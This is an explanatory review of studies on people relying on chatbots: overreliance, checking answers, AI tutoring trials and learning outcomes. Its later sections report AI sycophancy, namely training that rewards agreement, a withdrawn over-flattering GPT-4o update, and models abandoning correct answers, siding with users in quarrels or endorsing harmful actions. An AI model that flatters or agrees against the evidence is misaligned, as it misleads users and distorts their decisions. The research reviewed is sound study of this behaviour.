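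None of these participants had the option of saying "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that gave 3,132 people that option. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and the AI model nearly always got such details wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. When the advice appeared automatically, as it does above search results, people declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% for those without AI.

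In the experiment that measured confidence, people without the AI answered 28% of the questions correctly, and their average confidence was 30. With the AI, they answered 10% correctly, and their average confidence was 76. If we read the confidence scores as percentages, confidence exceeded accuracy by 2 points without the AI and by 66 points with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants had no obvious way of knowing that. Someone whose chatbot usually answers well would reasonably expect it to know about a famous film, and newer models often got most of these questions right. The experiment shows that people with a chatbot largely stop asking themselves whether they know enough to answer, but not that this would hurt them if the chatbot were usually right.

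Neither set of experiments tests Maynard's idea that a chatbot's manner is to blame, because nobody received the same wrong answers from a person.

### Who checks, and when

In both sets of experiments people had little besides the chatbot and their own judgment, but outside the laboratory they can look things up. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, a chatbot answer to each, and a button that opened a Google search. Half of the answers were wrong. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited, so the researchers did not have to rely on participants' own accounts.

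Most people either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did, with 82 visiting outside websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether they checked. People checked more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. This suspicion helped them reject wrong answers but also led them to reject right ones, and on balance their own answers were slightly less accurate when they were more suspicious.

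People who visited more websites were not more accurate either. One reason may be that Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which sources conflict. For example, they asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but a 2006 study of elephants became more famous, and many websites wrongly list elephants as the first. Someone who checked the chatbot's wrong answer could easily find a page that confirmed it. People who felt familiar with a topic were also more likely to accept a wrong answer about it. Maynard expects knowledge to protect people, but people can evidently feel familiar with a subject without knowing it.

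Half of the participants got a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Their odds of agreeing with its wrong answers were roughly double those of the other participants. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth makes people rely on a chatbot when it is misleading them. That goes a little beyond their data, because the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and only just missed statistical significance. Warmth may make people more likely to agree with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Warmth did not significantly change how accurate participants were or how often they checked.

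Trust mattered more than warmth. People who trusted chatbots were less likely to visit other sources and more likely to send further messages to the same chatbot. A survey of 153 frequent users in *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) appears to contradict this. It found no detectable link between how much people trusted chatbots and how often they said they double-checked the answers (a correlation of 0.01, where 0 means no linear relationship). Pyae suggests that checking is routine for regular users and compatible with trust.

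The difference probably arises because the researchers measured different things. Pyae asked people, mostly science and engineering students, whether they agreed with a single statement about double-checking, and 67% did. The statement did not specify where they checked, so a trusting user who asks the chatbot "are you sure?" may count that as double-checking, although Yazan and colleagues would record no outside source. When Pyae excluded five people who had given the same response to every item, the correlation moved to −0.12, still too weak to distinguish from zero. The tracked behaviour is better evidence about what people do, but most people who began that study left when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may be unusual.

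### When is checking worth it?

Accepting a chatbot's answer without checking it can be reasonable. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational". If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, a woman who asks it 100 questions and accepts every answer gets 90 right. To do better by using her own judgment, she has to reject wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which she rejects right ones, because the chatbot gives nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

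The participants who used the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment were much less discerning. They rejected 20% of wrong answers and 7% of right ones. At those rates, our user would catch 2 of the 10 errors and reject 6 or 7 correct answers. Even if she replaced both errors with correct answers, she would finish with about 85 right. Rejecting answers at those rates helps only if the chatbot is right less than about 73% of the time. People might well reject fewer answers from a chatbot they knew to be better, but the example shows why vague suspicion can do more harm than good.

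Looking something up is different, since it brings in new evidence. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors, with no false alarms. Each check then prevents 0.08 errors on average, so preventing one error takes 25 minutes of checking. If our user accepts all 100 answers unchecked, she saves 200 minutes and lets through 8 errors that she could have caught. If she loses 10 minutes to a typical error, she loses 80 minutes in total and is still 120 minutes ahead. If she loses an hour to each, she loses 480 minutes, more than twice what she saved through overreliance. With a chatbot that is right 99% of the time, preventing one error would take more than four hours of checking.

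It therefore makes sense to decide whether to check an answer by how much harm an error would do, not by how the answer sounds. People have good reason to check a voting deadline but little reason to check who won a tennis match in 1987. In the October audit, about one answer in 17 could have misled a voter. If each visit to an official website takes two minutes, avoiding one such answer would take a little over half an hour. This calculation requires a rough idea of how accurate the chatbot is on that kind of question, which users rarely have.

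### What helps

A good remedy has to make people more sceptical of wrong answers in particular. The most common remedy, a general warning, does poorly by that standard. Blanchard and colleagues report that warning medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far they followed its diagnostic advice. Another intervention, which drew attention to sources, made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims.

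More specific information seems to work better. In work that Blanchard and colleagues review, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. In another study, researchers reworded a model's explanations to match its internal confidence, which narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy.

A chatbot's warning that it is unsure has to be easy to find, though. In the propaganda test, NPR asked Meta AI about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI presented the story as a report by a French magazine, which had never published it. Its first caution, that it could find no official confirmation, came in the sixth paragraph, after many readers would have stopped.

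According to Blanchard and colleagues, explanations on their own made people rely more on both right and wrong answers and ask fewer follow-up questions. People still rated explained answers as better. In a shopping experiment, people were also more satisfied with an AI search tool than with ordinary search, even when the AI tool led them to less accurate decisions. Developers who judge features by user satisfaction will therefore tend to keep those that make errors harder to catch.

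Source links seem to help when people use them. Blanchard and colleagues associate citations with less reliance on wrong answers, perhaps because they make checking easier. But in the tracking experiment, where every answer came with working links, only 1% of the non-AI pages participants visited were ones the chatbot had linked to. As Spennemann predicted, few people followed the links, and most who wanted to check ran their own search. Linked sources also don't always support the answer. NPR cites a paper in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support in the sources they cited.

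Another proposal is to make people answer before they see the chatbot's answer. None of the planted-error experiments here required this, but a simple calculation shows how it could help. Suppose our user would get 60 of her 100 questions right alone, the chatbot gets 90 right, and they rarely make the same mistake. They will agree on about 54 questions and disagree on 46, and nearly all of the chatbot's 10 errors will be among the 46. She can find almost all of those errors by checking only the questions where they disagree. The method would work badly on puzzles like the bat and ball, where people tend to make the same mistake that was planted in the chatbot's answer. It also requires effort that many people use a chatbot to avoid.

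Financial incentives have a modest effect on how people answer when they have AI. Marcoccia and colleagues paid people 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and reminded them of this before every question. Among people with AI, the share of "I don't know" responses rose from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% among people without AI under the same terms. The share of correct answers among those with AI rose from 11% to 16%, and they consulted it somewhat less often.

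The most encouraging result comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92% compared with 88%. So people can evidently learn to be more suspicious of wrong answers without becoming more suspicious of right ones, at least within a single session. The experiment can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback, but the weaker results from money alone suggest that feedback accounted for much of the improvement. Even so, people rejected wrong answers only about five times as often as right ones (42% against 8%), and a user needs a ratio of nine to one to improve on a chatbot that is right 90% of the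 time. Outside a laboratory, few people find out straight away which answers were wrong.

Some users check a chatbot's answer with another AI. In the tracking experiment, people who tended to consult other AI sources were more accurate, though they may already have been better at searching. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert interviewed by NPR, recommends asking the same chatbot to look at the evidence again, and says the second answer is usually better. However, Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models relying on their built-in knowledge scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 at rating claims. Having the models write out their reasoning helped little and web search was not enough, but giving them carefully chosen evidence improved their ratings a lot. A second chatbot can also make the same mistakes as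 the first. Marcoccia and colleagues asked three leading models from different companies their hardest film question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, and all three got it wrong.

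## Do people learn less when a chatbot answers for them?

People may not learn much from a chatbot's answer, even when it is right. Some studies test people while they still have the chatbot, which measures what the person and the chatbot can do together. Others take the chatbot away first and measure what the person knows. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict in the results.

### Good practice, worse exam

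*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from autumn 2023 in which nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey practised maths in four 90-minute sessions. One group practised without AI. Another could use a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third could use a version that gave hints without revealing the answer. Afterwards everyone took a test without a chatbot.

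KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI but scored 17% lower on the test, the equivalent of scoring 50 instead of 60. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI and did no better or worse on the test.

Both chatbots would have looked excellent if the study had measured only practice. Bastani and colleagues suggest that students used the ordinary one as a "crutch", solving problems without the effort that makes practice useful. The other chatbot's hints largely removed the harm, but students who used it learned no more than those who worked alone, even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems.

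In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) compared maths practice software with and without AI help and found a milder version of the same gap. After a mistake, the help made students more likely to get the next attempt right. On a later test, though, even the best-performing version produced only marginally significant gains, mostly on one of the exercises students had practised.

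The measurement that matters depends on whether people will have the chatbot when they need the knowledge. Someone who only does a calculation at her desk, where she has a chatbot, may lose little by relying on it. But even people who always have a chatbot need some knowledge of their own to notice its mistakes.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

Without a chatbot, the students in Turkey would have worked the problems out themselves. An adult with a question about immigration or gardening would more likely use a search engine, so outside school it is usually better to compare chatbots with search engines.

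Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, compared chatbots with search engines in a study of 1,147 people in the UK. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false claims about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics and rated the claims again. Some used a search engine, and others used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral. Research increased belief in true claims and reduced belief in false ones, by almost exactly the same amount with either tool. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for the search users.

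This is good evidence that the chatbots did not do much worse than search, but it doesn't show that the two are equal. In the researchers' statistical model, doing research widened the gap between belief in true and false claims by 0.26. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. The lower end would mean that chatbot users gained about a third less than search users. To show equivalence, the whole range would have to fit within the limits that the researchers had set beforehand for a negligible difference, but it extended past both limits.

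Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found much the same in the United States. In two nationally representative experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, people who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help, but not substantially more or less than people who used Google.

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, found that people gained shallower knowledge from an LLM's summary than from ordinary search results, even when the core facts were the same in both. In seven experiments with 10,462 people, participants used one or the other to learn about a practical subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden. Melumad and Yun think web users learn more deeply because they have to find sources and put them together themselves.

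Participants used what they had learned to write advice for a friend, and 1,501 other people judged the advice without knowing how the writer had researched it. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that the judges found advice based on LLM summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

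Both results can be right, because the researchers measured different things. If one person reads a summary about growing tomatoes and another reads five websites, both would pass a quiz on whether tomatoes need sun. But the second would have more to tell a friend, having also learned about late frosts and seen gardeners disagree about pruning. Luettgau and colleagues gave something close to the quiz. Their participants had also seen the claims before they started, so they knew what to look up, which probably suits a tool that answers specific questions, whereas Melumad and Yun's participants had to work out for themselves what was worth knowing.

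I would put less weight on the advice-writing result than on a direct test of knowledge, though.

PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so people who had just read a summary may have known more than they wrote down. Neither team tested people weeks later, when the extra work of searching might matter more.

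Not all studies find that people learn more deeply from search. Taylor and Richey found that ChatGPT use directly improved people's comprehension of what they had researched, compared with using Google. In Ash, Galletta and Opocher's *BallotBot*, California voters answered questions about the November 2024 ballot measures using either a traditional digital voter guide or a chatbot with access to official voter guide information. The chatbot users did better on in-depth questions and were less overconfident. However, they could use the chatbot while answering, so the results do not show that they remembered more.

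### When an ordinary chatbot helps students

Some students learn more with a chatbot that has no special safeguards. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, asked undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an analytical essay, with or without ordinary generative AI. They supervised the sessions in person and then tested everyone without AI. Students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people's scores vary, and a gain of 0.27 would move an average student to about the 61st percentile.) The advantage was still there a week later. The two groups' essays, however, barely differed in quality.

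*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a gain of 0.23 standard deviations among 334 university students preparing for an exam. Some had only the textbook material, some could use an AI tutor whenever they liked, and some had to read on their own before they could use it. Students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to wait. This looks like the reverse of the result in Turkey, where the restricted chatbot was safer.

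The most likely explanation is that the chatbots replaced different kinds of work. A student learns algebra by solving problems, so she misses that practice when a chatbot solves them for her. But a student stuck on a difficult page learns little by staying stuck, and an explanation may let her read on. Making her wait for help would only hold her back. If this is right, "guardrails" are useful only when they protect work that students need to do themselves.

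AI tutors also do well when researchers or teachers build them for a particular course and students use them. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes a trial in which 194 Harvard students took one lesson in a class built around group work and another from an AI tutor their instructors had designed. Students learned about twice as much from the AI lesson as from the class, as measured by a test straight afterwards. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, made equivalent gains with human and AI tutors. Both kinds of tutor could see which questions the student had got wrong beforehand, but not the final test.

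### Three trials in schools and universities

Students in an ordinary classroom may not use an AI tutor, or may not use it well. Three randomized trials published in 2026 tested AI tutors under these conditions. One found a substantial gain in learning, another found a small gain, and the third found a loss.

The substantial gain was in Sierra Leone, in a trial of 1,763 students in 48 maths classes. Google DeepMind announced the result in June in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, and Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) gives the details. Half of the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons for eight weeks, while the other classes had their usual lessons. An outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Students in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations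 more than the others, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49.

In these lessons, teachers introduced the topic, had students work with Gemini in pairs, led a discussion and summed up. Guiding questions appeared in 76% of Gemini's messages and direct solutions in only 2%. The trial therefore tested a way of teaching that included a chatbot, and pair work or better-prepared lessons may account for some of the gain. Teachers in both groups received the same training, so a difference in training can't explain the gain.

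The gain would move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Google and Fab AI compare it to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of normal progress in low- and middle-income countries, a figure that is large partly because students there typically progress slowly. Stronger students benefited more. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation above average, and 0.06 for one who started equally far below. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 1,423 students with complete data, about a fifth fewer than enrolled. If the missing students differed between the two sets of classes, the true effect could be larger or smaller than estimated.

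*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. In randomly chosen grades, students who were behind in maths spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The tutor gave hints and asked questions but withheld answers. These students' scores showed a small gain of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year compared with students in the other grades.

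Khanmigo may have contributed little to these gains. Almost every student tried it, but the typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI suggest that the same amount of practice would have produced similar gains. Most of the schools also used other maths software in the comparison grades, so the trial did not compare an AI tutor with pencil-and-paper practice.

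Sal Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, emphasises a different figure from the study, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. That is a fair estimate of the whole programme's effect on students who stay in it, but we learn nothing more about the tutor from it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way.

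In autumn 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose half of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland to add a GPT-4o study assistant to their course websites. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026) reports the results for the 2,379 students in these courses. Between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the assistant, and recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower with the assistant, but this difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

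These effects are very large for a tool that few students used. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the assistant lowered grades only by harming its users, they would have to lose an average of about 1.9 standard deviations each to produce a fall of 0.29 standard deviations across all students with access. That would take an average student to roughly the bottom 3% of the class, in many cases after one session.

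So something else probably lowered the grades. Instructors may have changed how they taught once the assistant was available. The drop could also be due to chance, because there were only 30 instructors and they set the grades themselves, so a few strict markers in one group could shift the average. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost, who co-wrote the paper, told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that the study had produced no clear findings. The study is weak evidence that chatbots harm learning, and better evidence that students ignore a chatbot they have no particular reason to use.

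### Why the trials disagree

The most obvious difference is how much students used the tutor. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned lessons around it, and 69% of students in the Gemini classes reached the 12 hours the researchers had asked for. In Tennessee, students could open it with a click during compulsory practice, and in Maryland it was optional. Other trials also show that students use a tutor little when nobody plans lessons around it. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) tested an AI reading platform in elementary schools. Nearly half of the children working independently never used it, despite having time set aside, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week.

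The comparison conditions also differed. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so a chatbot had more room to improve on ordinary lessons there than in Tennessee, where many of the comparison students already had software that adapted to their level. In Maryland, students in both groups could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool on their own, so that trial measured the effect of adding one more chatbot, and we can't tell from it how the students would have done without any.

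How students used the chatbot mattered too. Liu and colleagues report that about 74% of requests to the Maryland assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode, which guides students towards an answer instead of supplying it. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, only 5% of conversations were mainly attempts to get an answer.

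Students can learn more from AI with better guidance. When Gallegos advised university students on how to learn with a course-specific assistant, their final-exam scores rose by 0.21 standard deviations. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed how AI was used in their own courses, and scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a wide plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59. Most of the assessments were supervised pen-and-paper exams, where students could not use AI. The trial is still some of the best evidence that AI can improve what university students know without its help.

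The average result across such studies can hide large differences between them. *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025, which combined the results of many studies and found generally positive effects on learning. In *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, the average gain in knowledge across 12 studies of LLM learning aids was 0.53 standard deviations, but the estimated range for a new study's result ran from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88. With a range that wide, the average is of almost no use to a teacher deciding whether to adopt a particular chatbot.

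### Brain recordings, a survey and the "Google effect"

People often cite two studies as evidence that chatbots weaken thinking itself, but both are less informative than the trials. In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues published an experiment in which 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The researchers recorded their brain activity using EEG, which picks up electrical signals through the scalp. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and most of them could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written.

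That is roughly what we should expect from people who did less of the writing. Taking the lift works your legs less than taking the stairs, but measuring your muscles during the ride would not show that they had wasted away. To look for a lasting effect, the researchers had some participants switch between ChatGPT and unaided writing in a final session, but only 18 people took part. Contractor and Reyes tested participants' knowledge a week later and found a gain, so their experiment is a better guide to what people learn while writing with AI.

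The other study, by Michael Gerlich (2025), surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more tended to score lower on critical thinking. Using AI may have weakened their thinking, or people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. The second explanation fits Shaw and Nave's finding that people with higher intelligence scores used the chatbot slightly less, if anything. Age could also produce the correlation if younger people use AI more and score lower for other reasons. A survey taken at one point in time cannot separate these possibilities.

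Psychologists had a similar argument about search engines. In 2011, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner asked people to type trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save the statements later remembered fewer than those who believed it would erase them. This became known as the "Google effect", although the participants did not use Google in that experiment.

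The paper's replication record is mixed. In 2018, a large project that repeated well-known social science experiments failed to reproduce another experiment in the paper, which had suggested that hard questions make people think of computers. The result about saved information has held up better. Schooler and Storm replicated it in 2021, but only when people had reason to think the computer would save the information reliably. People seem to put less effort into remembering what they expect to find again. This is often sensible, but less so with a chatbot than with a saved file, because a chatbot may give a different answer next time.

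## Do chatbots that agree with their users distort judgment?

A chatbot's answer can also depend on who is asking. Someone who asks whether her business plan is sound may get a warmer answer if she first says how proud of it she is. Such errors favour what the user already believes, so she is unlikely to notice them and may become more certain without learning anything. Many researchers fear that this pushes people towards more extreme opinions and worse decisions, and some experiments have found such effects. But in an experiment covering 30 decisions, an agreeable chatbot moved people away from their first inclination, which few experts had predicted.

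### Why training rewards agreement

Human raters tend to like agreement, so RLHF rewards it. Suppose raters compare two equally good assessments of a business plan and choose the more flattering one 55% of the time. Developers use such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers raters will like, so it will score flattery slightly higher. They then train the chatbot to get high scores. Between two otherwise equal answers, the flattering one always scores higher, so a slight preference among raters can lead the chatbot to flatter users almost every time.

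Sharma and colleagues published the best-known early study of chatbots that agree with their users in 2023. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they tested whether five AI assistants would match users' views, give way to them on matters of fact or repeat their mistakes. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites the same study as evidence that people's recorded preferences can favour an answer because it agrees with the user, even when it is no more truthful.

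Sycophancy can have other sources too. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes it as helpfulness taken to an extreme, since assuming that the user is right is an easy way to seem helpful. It cites work in which models became much worse at simple arithmetic after a user stated that 1 + 1 = 956446. Training a model to sound warmer can also make it more sycophantic and less accurate, as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* found.

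In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that praised and agreed with users so readily that the company withdrew it within days. In a May review, OpenAI explained that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which weakened the signals that had limited sycophancy. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article about why people choose agreeable AI, treats the review as evidence that rewarding popular answers produces agreement. Users who tried the update before its release had liked it, so their approval alone gave OpenAI no reason to hold it back.

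### How researchers measure sycophancy

Users are often right, so a chatbot that agrees with them is not necessarily being sycophantic. To test for sycophancy, researchers keep the question the same and change what the user seems to believe. In the study of warm models, they asked each question twice, once on its own and once with a wrong belief attached, such as "I think the answer is Sydney" after a question about Australia's capital. They counted only the additional errors in the second version, because a model that gets the question wrong both times lacks the knowledge.

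Another method is to argue with the chatbot after it has answered. Naveed and Fain did this with four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, using questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The ordinary version had the right answer at the end of the argument 60% of the time. The figure was 82% for a version instructed to put accuracy and independent judgment first, 45% for a mildly flattering version that could still raise concerns gently, and 9% for one instructed to agree with users even at the expense of accuracy. On a general knowledge test in which no user expressed an opinion, all four scored between 53% and 54%. So the instructions affected whether the model stuck to its answer, but not its general knowledge.

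Chatbots also adjust their feedback on a piece of work to match the user's opinion of it. Naveed and Fain asked for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, with and without a comment from the user. When the user said "I really like" the piece, the ordinary version's feedback was more positive in 95% of comparisons, excluding ties. When the user said "I really dislike" it, the feedback was more positive in only 2%.

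A chatbot can also soften its position to suit the user without reversing it, for example by telling a worried investor that a bad deal "might still work out". In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) tried to measure this. They took 349 claims, such as that daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious and depressed, and had two AI models write 32 prompts about each. Some prompts sounded convinced and others sceptical, but none was supposed to contain new evidence. The same two models then estimated how likely the user thought the claim was, based on the prompt, and how likely the chatbot's reply made it sound. Both estimates are converted to log-odds, and the score is 100 times the slope of the line relating the second to the first. A score of 0 means the replies don't change with the user's opinion, and 100 means they shift by as much as the opinion does.

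In August 2026, the leading models ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. If a chatbot with a score of 28 gives a claim a 50% chance when the user is undecided, it would give the same claim about 65% when the user is 90% sure of it. All the models did worse when the user gave them a task that took the claim for granted, even though Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where the truth clearly mattered. On those tasks, the leading models scored between 17 and 70, and a chatbot with a score of 70 would go from 50% to about 82%. The exact scores depend on how the prompts are worded. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by one of the two AI writers than on the other's, although the ranking hardly changed.

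None of these tests works well for questions with no agreed answer, such as "Was I wrong to skip my sister's wedding?" One solution is to describe the same quarrel from each side. Naveed and Fain did this with 1,591 quarrels, and in 25% of them the ordinary version of the model told each party that they were not in the wrong. Another solution is to compare the chatbot's verdicts with people's.

### Quarrels and apologies

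Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. On general requests for advice, people affirmed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, points out that the 49% must mean percentage points, because the most agreeable model, one of Meta's, affirmed users 94% of the time, 55 points above the human rate. The average model therefore affirmed users about 88% of the time, rather than the 58% that a 49% relative increase would give.

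These rates include only answers that gave a clear verdict. The typical model gave one on 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, so it would not have told most users with such questions that they were right. The human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columns, which may well be blunter than a friend's advice.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had decided against the poster, so the human rate of siding with the poster was 0% by design. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. A Reddit user who disagreed with the majority on one post in five would also look sycophantic by this standard, but Cheng and colleagues report that other baselines, including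 the judgments of paid online workers, led to the same conclusion. Models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, again counting only clear verdicts.

To test how such answers affect people, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. The 2025 preprint of the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, describes two of them, with 1,604 participants. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum in which Reddit users had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. Each person read an AI reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the Reddit users. On a seven-point scale, those who read the affirming reply rated themselves about 2 points more in the right, and they were about 1.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

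People may change their minds easily about a quarrel they never had. In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The effects were smaller but went the same way. People who talked to the agreeable chatbot felt 1 point more in the right and were half a point less willing to make amends. The flattery was realistic, since this chatbot affirmed users about as often as commercial ones do. But the researchers measured intentions, and some people who say they won't apologise do so later.

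An experiment that appears only in the final paper tested an assumption Maynard's hypothesis depends on. Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people the same replies but told some that an AI had written them and others that a person had. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgments just as much. Making an AI reply warm and human-like instead of neutral did not increase its influence either. People who were told they were right tended to believe it whatever the apparent source, so the chatbot's manner does not seem to have given it any special influence here.

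Participants did not seem to discount the flattery, since they were equally likely to call the agreeable and the critical adviser objective (Stanford University, 2026). People can recognise flattery when asked about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than ones designed not to be. But someone who already thinks she was right may see agreement as a sign that the adviser has judged fairly.

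These results are hard to interpret because the study compared the agreeable chatbot only with one that disapproved of what the user had done, not with a neutral chatbot or no chatbot. In the live conversations, people rated how right they were at about 5.2 out of 7 after talking to the agreeable chatbot and about 4.2 after talking to the critical one. Without knowing how people would have rated themselves before any conversation, we can't tell how much of the difference came from agreement raising the ratings and how much from criticism lowering them. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval.

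Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Cheng and Lee, have since made that comparison in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Their experiment on conflicts had 1,099 participants, and its neutral chatbot offered several perspectives without taking a side. After one conversation, the agreeable chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than the neutral one had. This does not contradict the earlier experiments, which measured whether people felt in the right and wanted to apologise. But it suggests that criticism from the other chatbot in those experiments produced much of the difference they found.

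### Politics and self-image

Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments to look for similar effects on political opinions and on how people see themselves. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that the first used sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots based on GPT-4o. According to Naveed and Fain's summary, sycophantic conversations about politics made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their certainty. They also made people more inclined to think themselves better than average, a form of overconfidence.

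These effects came from chatbots instructed to flatter. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, note that standard models had no effect on attitudes to the four polarised issues Rathje and colleagues studied. A developer or user could apparently set up a chatbot that makes people more extreme, but the chatbots most people were using did not do so in these conversations.

The effect on self-image may not build up over time either. Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal topics with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. When comparing themselves with the average person, those with an agreeable chatbot did not rate themselves significantly more favourably than those with a neutral one. Their slight tendency to rate themselves above the people in their own lives was too weak to distinguish from chance.

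### Thirty decisions

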